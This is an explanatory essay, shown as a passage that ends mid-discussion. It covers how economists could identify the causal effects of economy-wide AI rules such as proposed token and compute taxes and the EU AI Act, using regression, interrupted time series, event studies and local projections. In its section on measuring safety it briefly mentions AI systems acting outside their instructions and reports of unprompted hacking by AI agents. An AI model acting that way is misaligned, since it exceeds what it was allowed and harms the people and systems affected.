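# Learning the causal effects of AI policy from rules that apply to the whole economy at once

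## Uniform AI rules and what it means to know their effect

Policy evaluation is the branch of economics and statistics that tries to work out what a law or programme changed. Researchers usually compare people or firms that come under a policy with others that do not. Many of the policies that governments have adopted or proposed for artificial intelligence leave little room for this, because they apply to every firm or person in an economy from the same date. Such a rule, tax or ban is a uniform intervention. A national tax on AI use would be one, and the European Union's AI Act, which puts one set of duties on AI providers across the bloc, comes close. Once such a measure takes effect, nobody in the country remains outside it to show what would have happened without it.

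### The token and compute taxes of 2026

American lawmakers and economists debated a tax on AI use for much of 2026. A token tax would charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, and economists have begun using the counts to track AI's spread through the economy, as Rosalsky (2026) reports in *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age*. A compute tax would charge for the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. The two labels overlap, since PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes one compute tax that data-centre operators would pay and another that users would pay according to the tokens they consume.

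The most detailed of these proposals is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on 6 August with two fellow Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Large AI companies would owe a percentage of the value of the tokens they sell or a percentage of their AI revenue, whichever is larger. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% of token value and 3% of revenue while unemployment is 5% or less; both rise as unemployment rises. (At those rates, the token charge is larger only if a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its revenue.) Casar wants both measures because a company could otherwise lower its tax by redefining the token, as he explained in an interview reproduced in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026). Open-weight models, which anyone can download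 and run, have no seller to tax in the same way, so a company that deploys one would pay if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). The tax would fund a new federal agency that pays for jobs in areas such as housing construction and elder care.

Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes a separate bill that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced in September, with taxes on digital advertising, AI firms' excess profits and AI usage. The usage tax needs a unit. The bill taxes "computational processing" and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data, a choice the tax commentator Leahey (2026) found odd. In May, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the think tank American Action Forum, had doubted that anyone could say what one token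 is, in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The difficulty of defining a unit is a problem for tax collectors and later for anyone measuring the tax's effect, because versions of the tax with different units are different policies.

Supporters say such a tax would slow automation and raise money. Casar's office argues that it would save jobs by helping to offset the tax advantage a company gains when it replaces a worker with software. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation. But the two aims conflict, as the economists Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. A tax that sharply cuts AI use leaves less to tax, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI.

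The most common complaint is that the tax is too blunt. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist cited by PYMNTS, points out that more expensive computing would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and might push AI development abroad. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would accept a token tax on consumers' chatbots but not on AI that firms use in production, and they compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They worry about cascading, in which a tax on an input raises the price of everything made with it at later stages of production. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that workers would bear much of the burden, because investment would fall and wages would then fall too. Casar responds to the efficiency argument by saying that AI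 use would grow as unemployment grows, so revenue from taxing it would rise with the need for funding, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI.

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Albrecht agrees with Johnson that the tax would slow automation, but still considers it about as bad as a tax can be. So the two sides largely agree that people would use less AI, but dispute how much less and whether workers would gain or lose as a result.

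No government appears to have enacted a token or compute tax yet. Casar's bill went to two House committees, Kelly's had no co-sponsors the day after he introduced it, and the state measures covered in *States introduce AI tax changes* (Cohn, 2026) were also bills. In October, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) still listed the token tax as one of several options for legislators. Every claim about the tax's effect on jobs is therefore a prediction. The rest of this section explains why enacting the tax might not settle what that effect is.

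### Two outcomes, only one of them visible

Suppose Congress passes the tax and, two years after it takes effect, 158 million Americans have jobs. Casar could argue that the number would have been 157 million without the tax, and Michel could argue for 160 million. The employment statistics fit both claims equally well, because no statistical agency can measure what employment would have been without the tax.

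Statisticians write this down with a notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Let Y be the outcome of interest, here the number of people in work on a given date. Y(1) is the value Y takes on that date if the policy is in force, and Y(0) is the value it takes on the same date if the policy is not. These are the potential outcomes, and the causal effect is the difference between them:

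effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

In Casar's version the effect is 158 − 157, a gain of one million jobs, and in Michel's it is 158 − 160, a loss of two million. A country can't both have the tax and not have it at the same time, so only one of Y(1) and Y(0) can be observed. Once the country has the tax, Y(1) can be measured and Y(0) is the counterfactual, the outcome that would have occurred without the policy. If Congress had voted the bill down, Y(1) would be the unobserved outcome instead.

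The notation also requires us to specify what the law is being compared with, which public debate tends to skip. Casar's bill combines a tax with a jobs programme. If Y(0) stands for a country with neither, the difference measures the effect of the whole law. To learn how the tax alone affects employment, we have to compare a country under the law with one that funds the same jobs programme another way. The programme could easily add jobs while the tax removes them.

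When a policy covers only some firms, other firms can stand in for the missing outcome. Researchers call the firms under the policy the treated group and the firms outside it the control group. Write D = 1 for a treated firm and D = 0 for a control firm, and let E[… | D = 1] mean the average among treated firms. Then, as long as each firm's outcome depends only on its own treatment,

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + { E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] }

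The left-hand side is the observed difference between the two groups, which a researcher can compute. The right-hand side is the average effect on the treated firms, which the researcher wants to know, plus, in curly brackets, the difference that would have existed between the groups without the policy. If the treated firms were already growing faster, the raw comparison mixes that head start with the policy's effect. Choosing the treated firms by lottery makes the term in curly brackets zero on average, which is why researchers run randomised trials.

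Under a uniform intervention, D equals 1 for everyone. The average for D = 0 does not exist, so the researcher cannot compute even the flawed comparison on the left. Firms would still differ in how much AI they use, and therefore in how much the tax affects them, but it would affect all of them.

### Why more data does not supply the missing comparison

A larger sample helps with estimation but not with identification. Estimation means working out a quantity from a limited sample, and a larger sample makes the answer more precise. Identification comes first. An effect is identified if unlimited data of the same kind, together with stated assumptions, would leave only one value it could have. Without identification, a larger sample can make an estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true effect.

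In an invented example, a government introduces a safety rule for every firm that uses AI, and a year later a survey finds that 10% of firms had a serious AI failure. With a random sample of 400 firms, the standard error of that figure (its typical sampling error) is 1.5 percentage points. With 40,000 firms it is 0.15 points, and with a complete census there is no sampling error. But a larger sample only makes the estimate of Y(1), the outcome with the rule, more precise. The share of firms that would have failed without the rule could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the effect could be anywhere from +10 points, if the rule caused every failure, to −90 points, if it prevented failures at 90% of firms. That range is 100 points wide even with a complete census.

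Only an assumption or a comparison can narrow the range of possible effects. Someone who is sure that the rule cannot cause failures can exclude positive values, which leaves a range of −90 to 0. Someone who assumes that the failure rate would have stayed at the previous year's 14% gets a single number, a fall of 4 points, so the effect is identified under that assumption. But the census measured only the 10% failure rate under the rule, so it provides no way to check whether the rate would have been 14% without the rule.

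### One firm under the rule, or all of them

The formula for treated and control groups required each firm's outcome to depend only on its own treatment. Competition between firms routinely violates this condition, and "the effect of the rule" then has at least two meanings. A regulator may want to know the rule's effect on one firm while its competitors are exempt, or the national effect, which is the difference between outcomes with everyone under the rule and outcomes with no one under it.

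Suppose ten identical companies each employ 100 people and answer customer calls partly with people and partly with AI. A token tax leads any company that pays it to hand some work back from AI to people, which adds 5 jobs at that company. A company that pays the tax alone also has to charge more than its nine rivals, so it loses customers whose calls kept 27 of its people busy. Those customers go to the rivals, and each rival hires 3 people to serve them. If all ten companies pay, they raise their prices together and, provided customers buy as many calls as before, no customer has a reason to switch.

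| | Jobs at each taxed company | Jobs at each untaxed company | Jobs at all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company pays the tax | – | 100 | 1,000 |
| One company pays | 78 | 103 | 1,005 |
| All ten pay | 105 | – | 1,050 |

When only one company pays the tax, it employs 22 fewer people as a result. A researcher who compares it with its untaxed rivals finds a larger gap of 25 jobs, because the rivals have grown by taking some of its business. Multiplying the loss of 22 by ten gives a forecast of 220 jobs lost under a universal tax. In this example the universal tax actually adds 50 jobs nationally, so a pilot study that correctly measured the effect on one company would get the sign of the law's effect wrong.

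The gain depends on the numbers. If higher prices at every domestic company led customers to buy abroad or do without, and this cost each company a further 8 jobs, employment would settle at 97 per company and the national effect would be a loss of 30. Restrepo's and Michel's warnings about AI work moving overseas concern roughly this possibility. A trial on a single company could not test them, because we can learn little from one company's price rise about what customers do when every domestic price rises. Economists use the term "spillovers" for effects on firms or people that a policy does not directly cover.

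A regulator deciding whether to exempt one struggling firm needs to know the effect of changing the tax for one firm, while a legislature deciding whether to keep the tax needs to know the effect of changing it for the whole country. The same distinction applies to safety rules. If only one developer has to spend three extra months testing each model, it may fall behind its rivals and cut corners elsewhere to catch up. That pressure is weaker when every developer has to wait.

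### Measuring jobs and safety

Jobs are the easier outcome to count. Payroll records and household surveys give monthly figures for employment, hours and wages. The national effect should be measured by total employment across the economy, since a job that moves from a taxed firm to an untaxed one is not lost. Some members of Congress also want to count AI-related layoffs directly. Osmonbekov describes a bill that Jacobs co-introduced to make large employers and federal agencies disclose such layoffs, and a bipartisan Senate bill to improve federal tracking of them. Those counts would be useful, but they depend on a causal judgement. An employer who reports a layoff as AI-related is claiming that it would not have happened without AI, and may be wrong or have reasons to misreport. Layoff counts also leave out people whom a firm would otherwise have hired.

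Safety here concerns harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or systems acting outside their instructions. A token tax could affect safety even though the tax's sponsors talk mostly about work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes systemic risks from rapid frontier development among the costs that AI can shift onto others. The obvious measure of safety is the number of harmful incidents in a year, weighted by severity. For instance, Roll Call mentions reports of unprompted hacking by AI agents, and a regulator could count such cases.

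A rule's measured effect can depend on whether incidents are counted in total or per unit of use. If a tax cut token use by 20% and incidents by 10%, the country would have fewer incidents, but incidents per token would rise by 12.5%. That would be an improvement to a legislature worried about total harm, but not to an engineer who wanted to know whether AI systems had become safer.

Researchers can learn little about the gravest harms from yearly counts because those harms are so rare. A country might record no AI catastrophe in the five years before a rule or the five years after it, even if the rule halved the risk. Researchers therefore use a proxy outcome, a frequent and measurable event that stands in for a rare or slow one. For example, they might measure how often models fail a standard safety test. They must then assume how much a change in the proxy reveals about the risk of catastrophe,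 and that assumption needs its own evidence.

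## Why comparing an economy before and after a rule misleads

When a rule applies to everyone from the same day, the easiest substitute for a control group is a comparison with the past. A regulator can compare the number of AI incidents in the two years before the rule with the number in the two years after, assuming that nothing else would have changed that number.

### One switch and two possible causes

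Economists usually write the comparison as a regression, an equation that splits an outcome into contributions from different causes:

Y_t = a + bD_t + cX_t + e_t

Here Y_t is the outcome in period t, say the number of serious AI incidents in a quarter. D_t is 0 before the rule starts and 1 from the quarter it starts. X_t is some other influence, such as how capable the AI models in use are, and e_t is the combined effect of all remaining influences, which we assume is unrelated to D and X. The causal effect of the rule is b.

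Suppose a researcher has no data on X and regresses Y on D alone. In a large sample the estimate is Cov(D, Y)/Var(D), where Var(D) measures how much D varies and Cov(D, Y) measures how far D and Y move together. Substituting the equation for Y gives

Cov(D, Y)/Var(D) = b + c·Cov(D, X)/Var(D)

The constant a drops out because it never varies, and e drops out by assumption. The last term is the omitted-variable bias. It has a simple meaning here because D is only ever 0 or 1. If a share p of the quarters come after the rule, Var(D) equals p(1 − p), and Cov(D, X) equals p(1 − p) times the change in the average of X. The p(1 − p) cancels, which leaves

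bias = c × (average X after the rule − average X before it)

So the bias disappears only if X has no effect on the outcome or has the same average in both periods. Model capability has risen so steadily that its average would differ between two successive periods of any length.

Measuring X and including it in the regression solves the problem if X also moves at times when D stands still, because those movements reveal c. It doesn't help if X makes a single jump on the same date as D. Imagine a country that counts serious AI incidents for sixteen quarters. In the ninth quarter a safety rule takes effect, and in the same quarter developers release a new generation of models, which firms adopt immediately. Incidents average 200 a quarter before and 230 after. If X is 0 before the new generation and 1 from its release, X_t equals D_t in every quarter and the regression becomes

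Y_t = a + (b + c)D_t + e_t

The researcher can estimate only the sum, b + c = 30. The rule may have prevented 40 incidents a quarter while the new models caused 70 more. It may also have done nothing, or caused 10 of the extra incidents while the models caused 20. More quarters of data would not separate the two effects.

A small gap between the two dates helps only a little. If the new models had arrived one quarter before the rule, only that quarter would show incidents with the new models and without the rule. If quarterly incidents normally had a standard deviation of 25, an estimate that the rule prevented 40 incidents would have a standard error of about 27, so the data would be compatible with anything from 92 prevented to 12 added. The estimate would also require firms to finish adopting the new models within that single quarter, which is unlikely.

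It is easy to overlook how few rule changes a large dataset covers. In *Does EU regulation stifle innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević compare the periods before and after three sets of EU measures: the 2018 privacy law (GDPR), the European Green Deal of 2019–2020 and the AI Act of 2024. Their data cover 4.7 million patent applications, but they still include only one change from before the AI Act to after it, and the Green Deal's dates overlap with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

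### Rules adopted because of the problem

In the sixteen-quarter example, the rule and the models arrived together by coincidence. But governments often adopt a policy because conditions are changing, which economists call policy endogeneity.

Nakamura and Steinsson (2017), in *Identification in Macroeconomics*, illustrate the problem with the interest-rate cuts of 2008. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut rates aggressively that year because falling house prices and other shocks were already damaging households, firms and banks. A researcher who regressed changes in output on changes in interest rates might conclude that cutting rates makes output fall, because the regression measures the combined effect of the cuts and the crisis that prompted them. In the bias formula, the crisis is X. It lowered output and coincided with the cuts, so the bias was negative, and large enough to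 hide any benefit from the cuts.

Casar's token tax would have this problem by design. Its rates depend on unemployment, so years with a high token tax would tend to have high unemployment, even if the tax saved jobs.

Endogeneity can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose incidents fluctuate around 200 a quarter and a legislature passes a safety rule after a quarter with 280. If the extra 80 were bad luck, incidents would probably fall back to near 200 the next quarter even without the rule. Someone comparing the quarters before and after the rule would credit it with preventing about 80 incidents.

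The usual response is to measure the conditions that led to the policy and control for them in the regression. This assumes that the controls capture everything relevant that policymakers reacted to, which Nakamura and Steinsson consider a much stronger assumption than it sounds. The Fed reacts to a huge amount of information, and many of the things it reacts to matter on only a few dates. On 17 September 2001, for example, it cut its target rate from 3.5% to 3% because of the terrorist attacks six days earlier. Standard statistical models of monetary policy control for a few variables such as output and inflation, which did not yet reflect the attacks. Nakamura and Steinsson point out that these models therefore treat the cut as a policy change unrelated to the economy, although its cause was obvious. The same error would occur if an AI regulator tightened its rules after a confidential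 report of a near miss, and outsiders might never learn the cause.

### Friedman's thermostat

A policy that responds very well to changing conditions can look as if it has no effect. This is called Friedman's thermostat, after the economist Milton Friedman. In *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003), he compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature in the same room with a fairly good one. Between 1988 and 1997, money changed hands faster and faster, which would normally push up prices, and the Fed held growth in the money supply to 3.2% a year. When money began to circulate more slowly, the Fed raised that growth to 7.5%. Inflation stayed low and fairly stable throughout. Anyone who looked only at money growth and inflation could have concluded that the two were largely unrelated.

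The economist Nick Rowe retold the argument with a driver who presses the accelerator going uphill and eases off going downhill. If the driver does this perfectly, the car's speed never changes. Rowe wrote, in a passage carried by Washington Monthly, that an observer should then find no correlation between the car's speed and either the accelerator or the hills.

The algebra uses the same regression, except that D is now a dial that the regulator can turn. Let D be the strictness of a safety rule, X the danger of the models in use and Y the resulting level of harm. Strictness reduces harm, so b is negative, and danger increases it, so c is positive. A regulator who observes the danger perfectly and wants to keep harm constant sets

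D_t = −(c/b)X_t

Since b is negative, this means more strictness when models are more dangerous. Substituting it into the regression gives

Y_t = a − cX_t + cX_t + e_t = a + e_t

Harm no longer varies with strictness or danger, so it is uncorrelated with both. The bias formula gives the same result, because under this policy Cov(D, X)/Var(D) equals −b/c. The bias is therefore −b, and the estimated effect is b − b = 0, however large b is. Controlling for X doesn't help, because X is an exact multiple of D.

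The result doesn't require a perfect regulator. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that continually adjusts its action to hold one variable steady against random disturbances. The variable still moved about one twenty-third as much as the disturbances. Over a million time steps, the controller's action had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it directly affected and −0.999 with the disturbance, even though the action and the disturbance had no direct effect on each other. A researcher who inferred causes from these correlations would have drawn the wrong causal diagram.

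A steady number of incidents does not prove that a rule works, because the number would also stay steady under a useless rule if the danger never changed. To tell a working rule from a useless one, researchers need outside evidence that the danger rose, or that stricter rules reduce harm. Friedman, for example, could point to earlier decades in which the Fed had controlled inflation badly.

Suppose the regulator also makes mistakes that are unrelated to danger. These add a term u_t to strictness, so that D_t = −(c/b)X_t + u_t. Harm is then a + bu_t + e_t. A researcher who could separate u_t from the rest of D_t could use these mistakes to recover b by regressing harm on u_t alone.

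### Finding policy changes with unrelated causes

Researchers using narrative identification try to find u by reading what policymakers wrote at the time. In 1989 the economists Christina and David Romer searched Federal Reserve records for episodes in which the Fed had tried to slow the economy to reduce inflation. They found six since the Second World War and later added a seventh. Unemployment rose sharply after each one. The method assumes that the policymakers' recorded reasons were unrelated to anything else that was about to change the outcome.

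Nakamura and Steinsson consider the approach valuable but list several objections to it. Other researchers can't easily repeat the selection of episodes, so the Romers may have picked dates, perhaps unconsciously, that suited their conclusion. With only seven episodes, another cause could also coincide with them by chance, and Hoover and Perez argued in 1994 that the dates closely matched those of oil shocks. Two other critics argued that earlier economic data could have predicted the episodes, which would mean the Fed was reacting to something after all. The Romers answered one of them, Leeper, by re-estimating his prediction model seven times, leaving out a different episode each time, and found that it could not predict the omitted episode.

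For an AI rule, a researcher would read committee reports, consultation papers and speeches to find out why the rule was passed and why it started when it did. Governments have openly passed many AI rules in response to growing AI risk, and the method has to exclude such responses. The start date may be more arbitrary than the decision to legislate, for instance if it depended on an election or a parliamentary calendar. But one rule provides only one episode, and even if a government had picked the date by lottery, a new model generation could have arrived in the same quarter.

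A policy's effects are easier to identify when the policy changes direction several times. The Fed under Paul Volcker raised interest rates sharply from October 1979, let them fall by 9 percentage points in the spring and summer of 1980, and then raised them again to nearly 20%. Output fell, recovered and fell again with these changes. Any other cause would have to reverse on roughly the same dates to explain this pattern, which rules out most candidates, though Nakamura and Steinsson note that oil shocks and temporary credit controls also occurred during those years. Similarly, a government that suspended an AI rule and later restored it would provide better evidence of the rule's effects than one that kept it in force throughout.

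### Extending the old trend

A simple before-and-after comparison assumes that the outcome would have stayed level without the rule. In an interrupted time series, the researcher assumes instead that it would have continued along its previous trend. The method is common in public health, where whole populations often come under a measure at once, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, set out the steps. In the notation used above, with the rule starting at time t₀, the equation is

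Y_t = a + gt + bD_t + h(t − t₀)D_t + e_t

The slope before the rule is g. The rule may cause an immediate jump, b, and a change in slope, h. The original tutorial had t instead of (t − t₀) in the last term, which would make b the gap between the two trend lines at time zero, perhaps years before the rule. A *Corrigendum* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2020) fixed the equation.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues use Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005, as their worked example. Using 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events such as heart attacks, they estimate that the ban reduced admissions by 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 14%. The design suits this case because the ban started on a definite day and existing evidence suggested that the short-term risk to the heart fades soon after exposure to smoke ends. Lung cancer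 would have been a poor choice of outcome because it takes so long to develop. But hospitals had also been introducing a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, and a new test can change the number of cases recorded. The researchers also recommend deciding in advance whether to expect a jump, a change of slope or a delay, since a researcher who chooses after seeing the data may be fitting noise.

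Trends in AI are much harder to extrapolate than trends in hospital admissions. Suppose a country records 50, 100, 200 and 400 AI incidents over four years, introduces a rule at the start of the fifth, and records 600 that year. A straight line fitted to the first four years predicts 475 for the fifth, so the rule appears to have added 125 incidents. But if incidents would have doubled again without the rule, to 800, the rule prevented 200. Doubling fits the first four years better, but no exponential trend lasts forever, and the data can't show whether growth was about to slow anyway.

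Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, used this kind of before-and-after design to study medical AI. They asked whether the announcement of the AI Act changed the number of AI-enabled medical devices that regulators approved, new patent filings for AI healthcare products, or venture capital funding for small AI healthcare companies in the EU. Their six years of data come from the US Food and Drug Administration, the OECD, the Health AI Register and the World Intellectual Property Organization's patent database. They found no sustained, statistically significant change after the announcement, except that average values in the OECD data differed between EU and non-EU countries. They conclude that, contrary to earlier warnings, the announcement did not significantly change the number of devices approved in the EU.

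The result is evidence against a sudden collapse in approvals, but failing to find a significant change does not show that nothing changed. Suppose a register adds an average of ten AI devices a month, with the random variation expected of such counts, and a rule starts halfway through six years of data. Allowing for a straight-line trend doubles the standard error of the estimated change when the rule starts, to about 1.5 devices a month. If the rule reduced approvals by 10%, or one device a month, a standard test would detect the fall only about one time in ten.

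The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* dates the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which classifies medical software by risk, to May 2021. Because the two came only a month apart, a data series for medical devices alone mostly shows their combined effect, along with that of rapid improvements in AI over the same years. Approvals, patents and funding measure market access and innovation. A fall in approvals could mean either that regulators kept dangerous devices off the market or that they delayed good ones.

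### Share prices around the news

The shorter the interval around a policy change, the fewer other things can change within it. When the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in February 1973, monthly changes in the real exchange rate between the US and Germany became more than four times as variable in the following two years as in the previous two. The break was so large and abrupt that Nakamura and Steinsson find it hard to think of another explanation. In their work on monetary policy, they use a 30-minute window around each Fed announcement. They assume that the announcement causes most of the movement in interest rates during that window, and that prices already reflect what the public knew beforehand.

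This works for outcomes that react within minutes. Nakamura and Steinsson explain that the policy surprises in such windows are small, so their effect on output several quarters later is too small to detect among everything else that affects output. Effects on employment and accidents are hard to measure for the same reason. Researchers studying how a rule affects companies therefore tend to use share prices, in a design called an event study.

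The first step is to work out how much of a share's movement was unusual. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard formula:

abnormal return = R_i − α_i − β_i·R_m

R_i is the return on firm i's shares that day, and R_m is the return on the whole market. The researcher uses about a year of earlier data to estimate α_i and β_i, which describe the usual relation between the firm's return and the market's. Suppose α_i is zero and β_i is 1.2. If the market rises 0.5%, the share's expected return is 0.6%. If the share falls 1% instead, its abnormal return is −1.6%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the days around the news.

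When a rule applies to every firm, subtracting the market's movement can hide a loss that they all share. If a token tax made every share in a country fall by 3%, the market return would also be −3%, and a typical firm with a β of 1 and an α of zero would have an abnormal return of zero. The method still shows which firms lost more than others.

Other news can also fall inside the window. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranks firms by how closely their shares follow AI developments and finds that the return advantage of the most AI-sensitive firms is stronger around major model releases. A release in the same week as a regulatory announcement could therefore distort the result. Averaging over many announcements reduces this risk. In *Policy Shocks and Algorithmic Infrastructure Dependence*, Leippold, Senni and Vaghefi (2026) studied nineteen policy events connected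 with US export controls between 2018 and 2025. They scored firms on their dependence on cloud platforms, AI chips and semiconductor supply chains, and found that firms one standard deviation more dependent had abnormal returns about 0.2% lower over three days. Individual shares often move by several times that amount for unrelated reasons, so an effect this small would be hard to detect around one date.

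Policy reversals help separate a policy's effects from those of other events, as they did with interest rates. Beyer, Tong and Zhou (2026), in *Trade Policy Shocks and Corporate Valuations*, found that the valuations of firms with more exposure to US trade fell the most after the US tariff announcement of 2 April 2025 and rebounded most strongly after the government announced a pause. Unrelated bad news on 2 April would not explain the rebound.

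An announcement may also reveal information about the world. Nakamura and Steinsson found that when the Fed raised rates unexpectedly, forecasters expected faster growth, apparently because they inferred that the Fed was optimistic about the economy. If investors took a sudden AI safety rule as a sign that the government had learned of a serious danger, AI companies' shares might fall because of the danger, even if the rule itself cost the companies very little.

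The International Monetary Fund working paper *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (August 2026) is an event study of the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Firms that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI workers had higher returns around the announcement. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, for firms whose EU presence was stable and concentrated, and for firms with previous compliance experience. Firm size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain it. The paper's interpretation is that investors value "jurisdictional capital", meaning experience with EU regulation that makes new rules easier to handle. In line with this, these firms also increased the share of their revenue from the EU when their competitors were less established there.

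The finding concerns differences between firms, so it does not show that the AI Act raised the value of the companies it covers. If the proposal had lowered share prices by 2% at well-established firms and by 5% at the others, the first group would have done 3 percentage points better even though every firm lost value. The proposal was also only partly new to investors in April 2021, and share prices would have moved only on the part they had not expected. *Navigating the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act for Healthcare* traces the proposal back to a coordinated plan in 2018 and a White Paper in 2020. Investors were also reacting to a draft. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and its high-risk rules had still not taken effect in August 2026, when World Commerce Review (2026) noted that they had been delayed past the planned date of 2 August.

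A change in share prices after a safety rule doesn't reliably show whether the rule made people safer, because share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn. If the rule keeps smaller competitors out of the market, the shares of established firms may rise even if their AI systems become no safer. Share prices may also fall after a rule that prevents accidents whose costs would have fallen on the public, since shareholders gain little from preventing those accidents and may have to pay for it.

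## Delays, early reactions and start dates that move

Unlike share prices, jobs and accidents can take months or years to respond to a rule, and firms may change their behaviour before it applies. A researcher who compares the wrong months can miss an effect or badly misjudge its size, even if nothing else in the economy changed.

In 1948 Friedman warned that "long and variable lags" could turn a government's attempts to steady the economy into one more random disturbance. For example, a government might run a deficit to end a slump, but most of the stimulus might arrive after the recovery had begun. He and the economist Anna Schwartz later examined 18 business cycles and found that growth in the money supply peaked about 16 months before business activity on average, with gaps ranging from 6 to 29 months. *The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation*, which uses British and American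 data from 1953 to 2001, confirms his finding that monetary policy takes more than a year to have its peak effect on inflation.

Friedman counted the time a government takes to notice a problem, the time it takes to act, and the time before the action has an effect. For an AI rule, a more useful division is the delay from problem to rule, from rule to compliance, and from compliance to outcome. The AI Act entered into force more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. Companies then need time to interpret their duties, document their systems and redesign some of them. Even after a company complies, accidents may not fall until its customers replace the older version.

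A legislature can shorten the delay from problem to rule by writing its response into law in advance. Casar's token tax would do this by tying its rates to unemployment. But Friedman thought governments could do little about the delay between an action and its effects. The token tax would still face this delay, because employers would take time to change their hiring plans.

### A separate estimate for each delay

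When economists don't know how long a policy takes to work, they often estimate its effect separately at each delay, or horizon. The method is called local projection, and Òscar Jordà introduced it in 2005. In simplified form the equation is

Y_{t+h} = a_h + b_h·P_t + c_h·W_t + e_{t+h}

P_t is the change in policy in period t, W_t is the set of conditions already known by then, and Y_{t+h} is the outcome h periods later. The researcher runs a separate regression for each h, starting at h = 0. The coefficients b_0, b_1, b_2, … show how the effect grows or fades over time.

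*Local Projections or VARs?* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2025) explains that local projections do not solve the identification problem, so researchers still have to find policy changes whose causes are unrelated to the outcome being studied. The main alternative, vector autoregression, models how variables move from one period to the next and extrapolates to longer horizons. Its estimates are more precise, especially beyond a year, but they can be wrong if the short-run pattern doesn't continue. The paper recommends local projections because their wide margins of error reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

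Economists usually apply local projections to decades of data with many policy changes. With a single uniform AI rule, P_t equals 1 in one quarter and 0 in all the others. The regression then fits that quarter exactly, and b_h is the gap between the outcome h quarters after the rule and a forecast based on the other quarters. With only one policy change, the effects of other events during those h quarters don't average out, so b_h includes them too.

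A rule's effect is harder to detect the longer it takes to appear, because more unrelated shocks accumulate in the meantime. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* points out that the outcome at horizon h depends on every shock between t and t + h. Suppose that each quarter, unpredictable events permanently shift a country's quarterly number of AI incidents, and that these shifts are independent with a standard deviation of 25. Their total over h quarters then has a standard deviation of 25√h, which is 25 after one quarter and about 71 after eight. A rule that prevents 40 incidents a quarter would stand out moderately well if it worked within one quarter. If it took two years, its effect would be little more than half the size of a typical random change over that period.

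Testing for an effect at many horizons also creates more chances to find one by accident. If a rule had no effect and we ran twelve independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, at least one would be significant 46% of the time. The true figure would be lower because estimates at neighbouring horizons overlap, but researchers should still choose the horizons, too, before seeing the data.

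### When the models change faster than the rule works

Developers replace AI models so often that a slow rule may never be tested on the models it was written for. Suppose a rule takes two years to reduce incidents by 20%, and developers release a new generation every four months, so that six generations arrive before the rule has its full effect. The country starts with 100 incidents a month, and each generation would raise that number by 8% without the rule. After two years, the country has 127 incidents a month instead of 159.

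A researcher sees only the 127, and has to assume how much each generation would have added:

| Assumed rise per generation | Predicted incidents without the rule | Apparent effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 119 | 6% more incidents |
| 5% | 134 | 5% fewer incidents |
| 8% (the true rate) | 159 | 20% fewer incidents |

An error of a few percentage points per generation can therefore change the sign of the estimated effect. If the rule had worked within one generation, the same errors would have mattered much less. Assuming a rise of 3% would still have given an estimated reduction of 16%.

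Measuring earlier reduces this problem, but if the reduction builds up gradually, data from the first six months may miss most of it. Even a correct estimate after two years describes the rule's effect on the sixth new generation of models, which may fail in different ways from the models that prompted the rule.

### Stockpiling before chip controls

An anticipation effect is a change in behaviour that happens before a rule applies, because people expect it to apply. US controls on chip exports to China provide a well-measured example. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with existing controls, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 in case Washington restricted it too. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that they asked for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end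 of May 2025. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of that year. Nvidia's total sales in China over the previous financial year were $17 billion.

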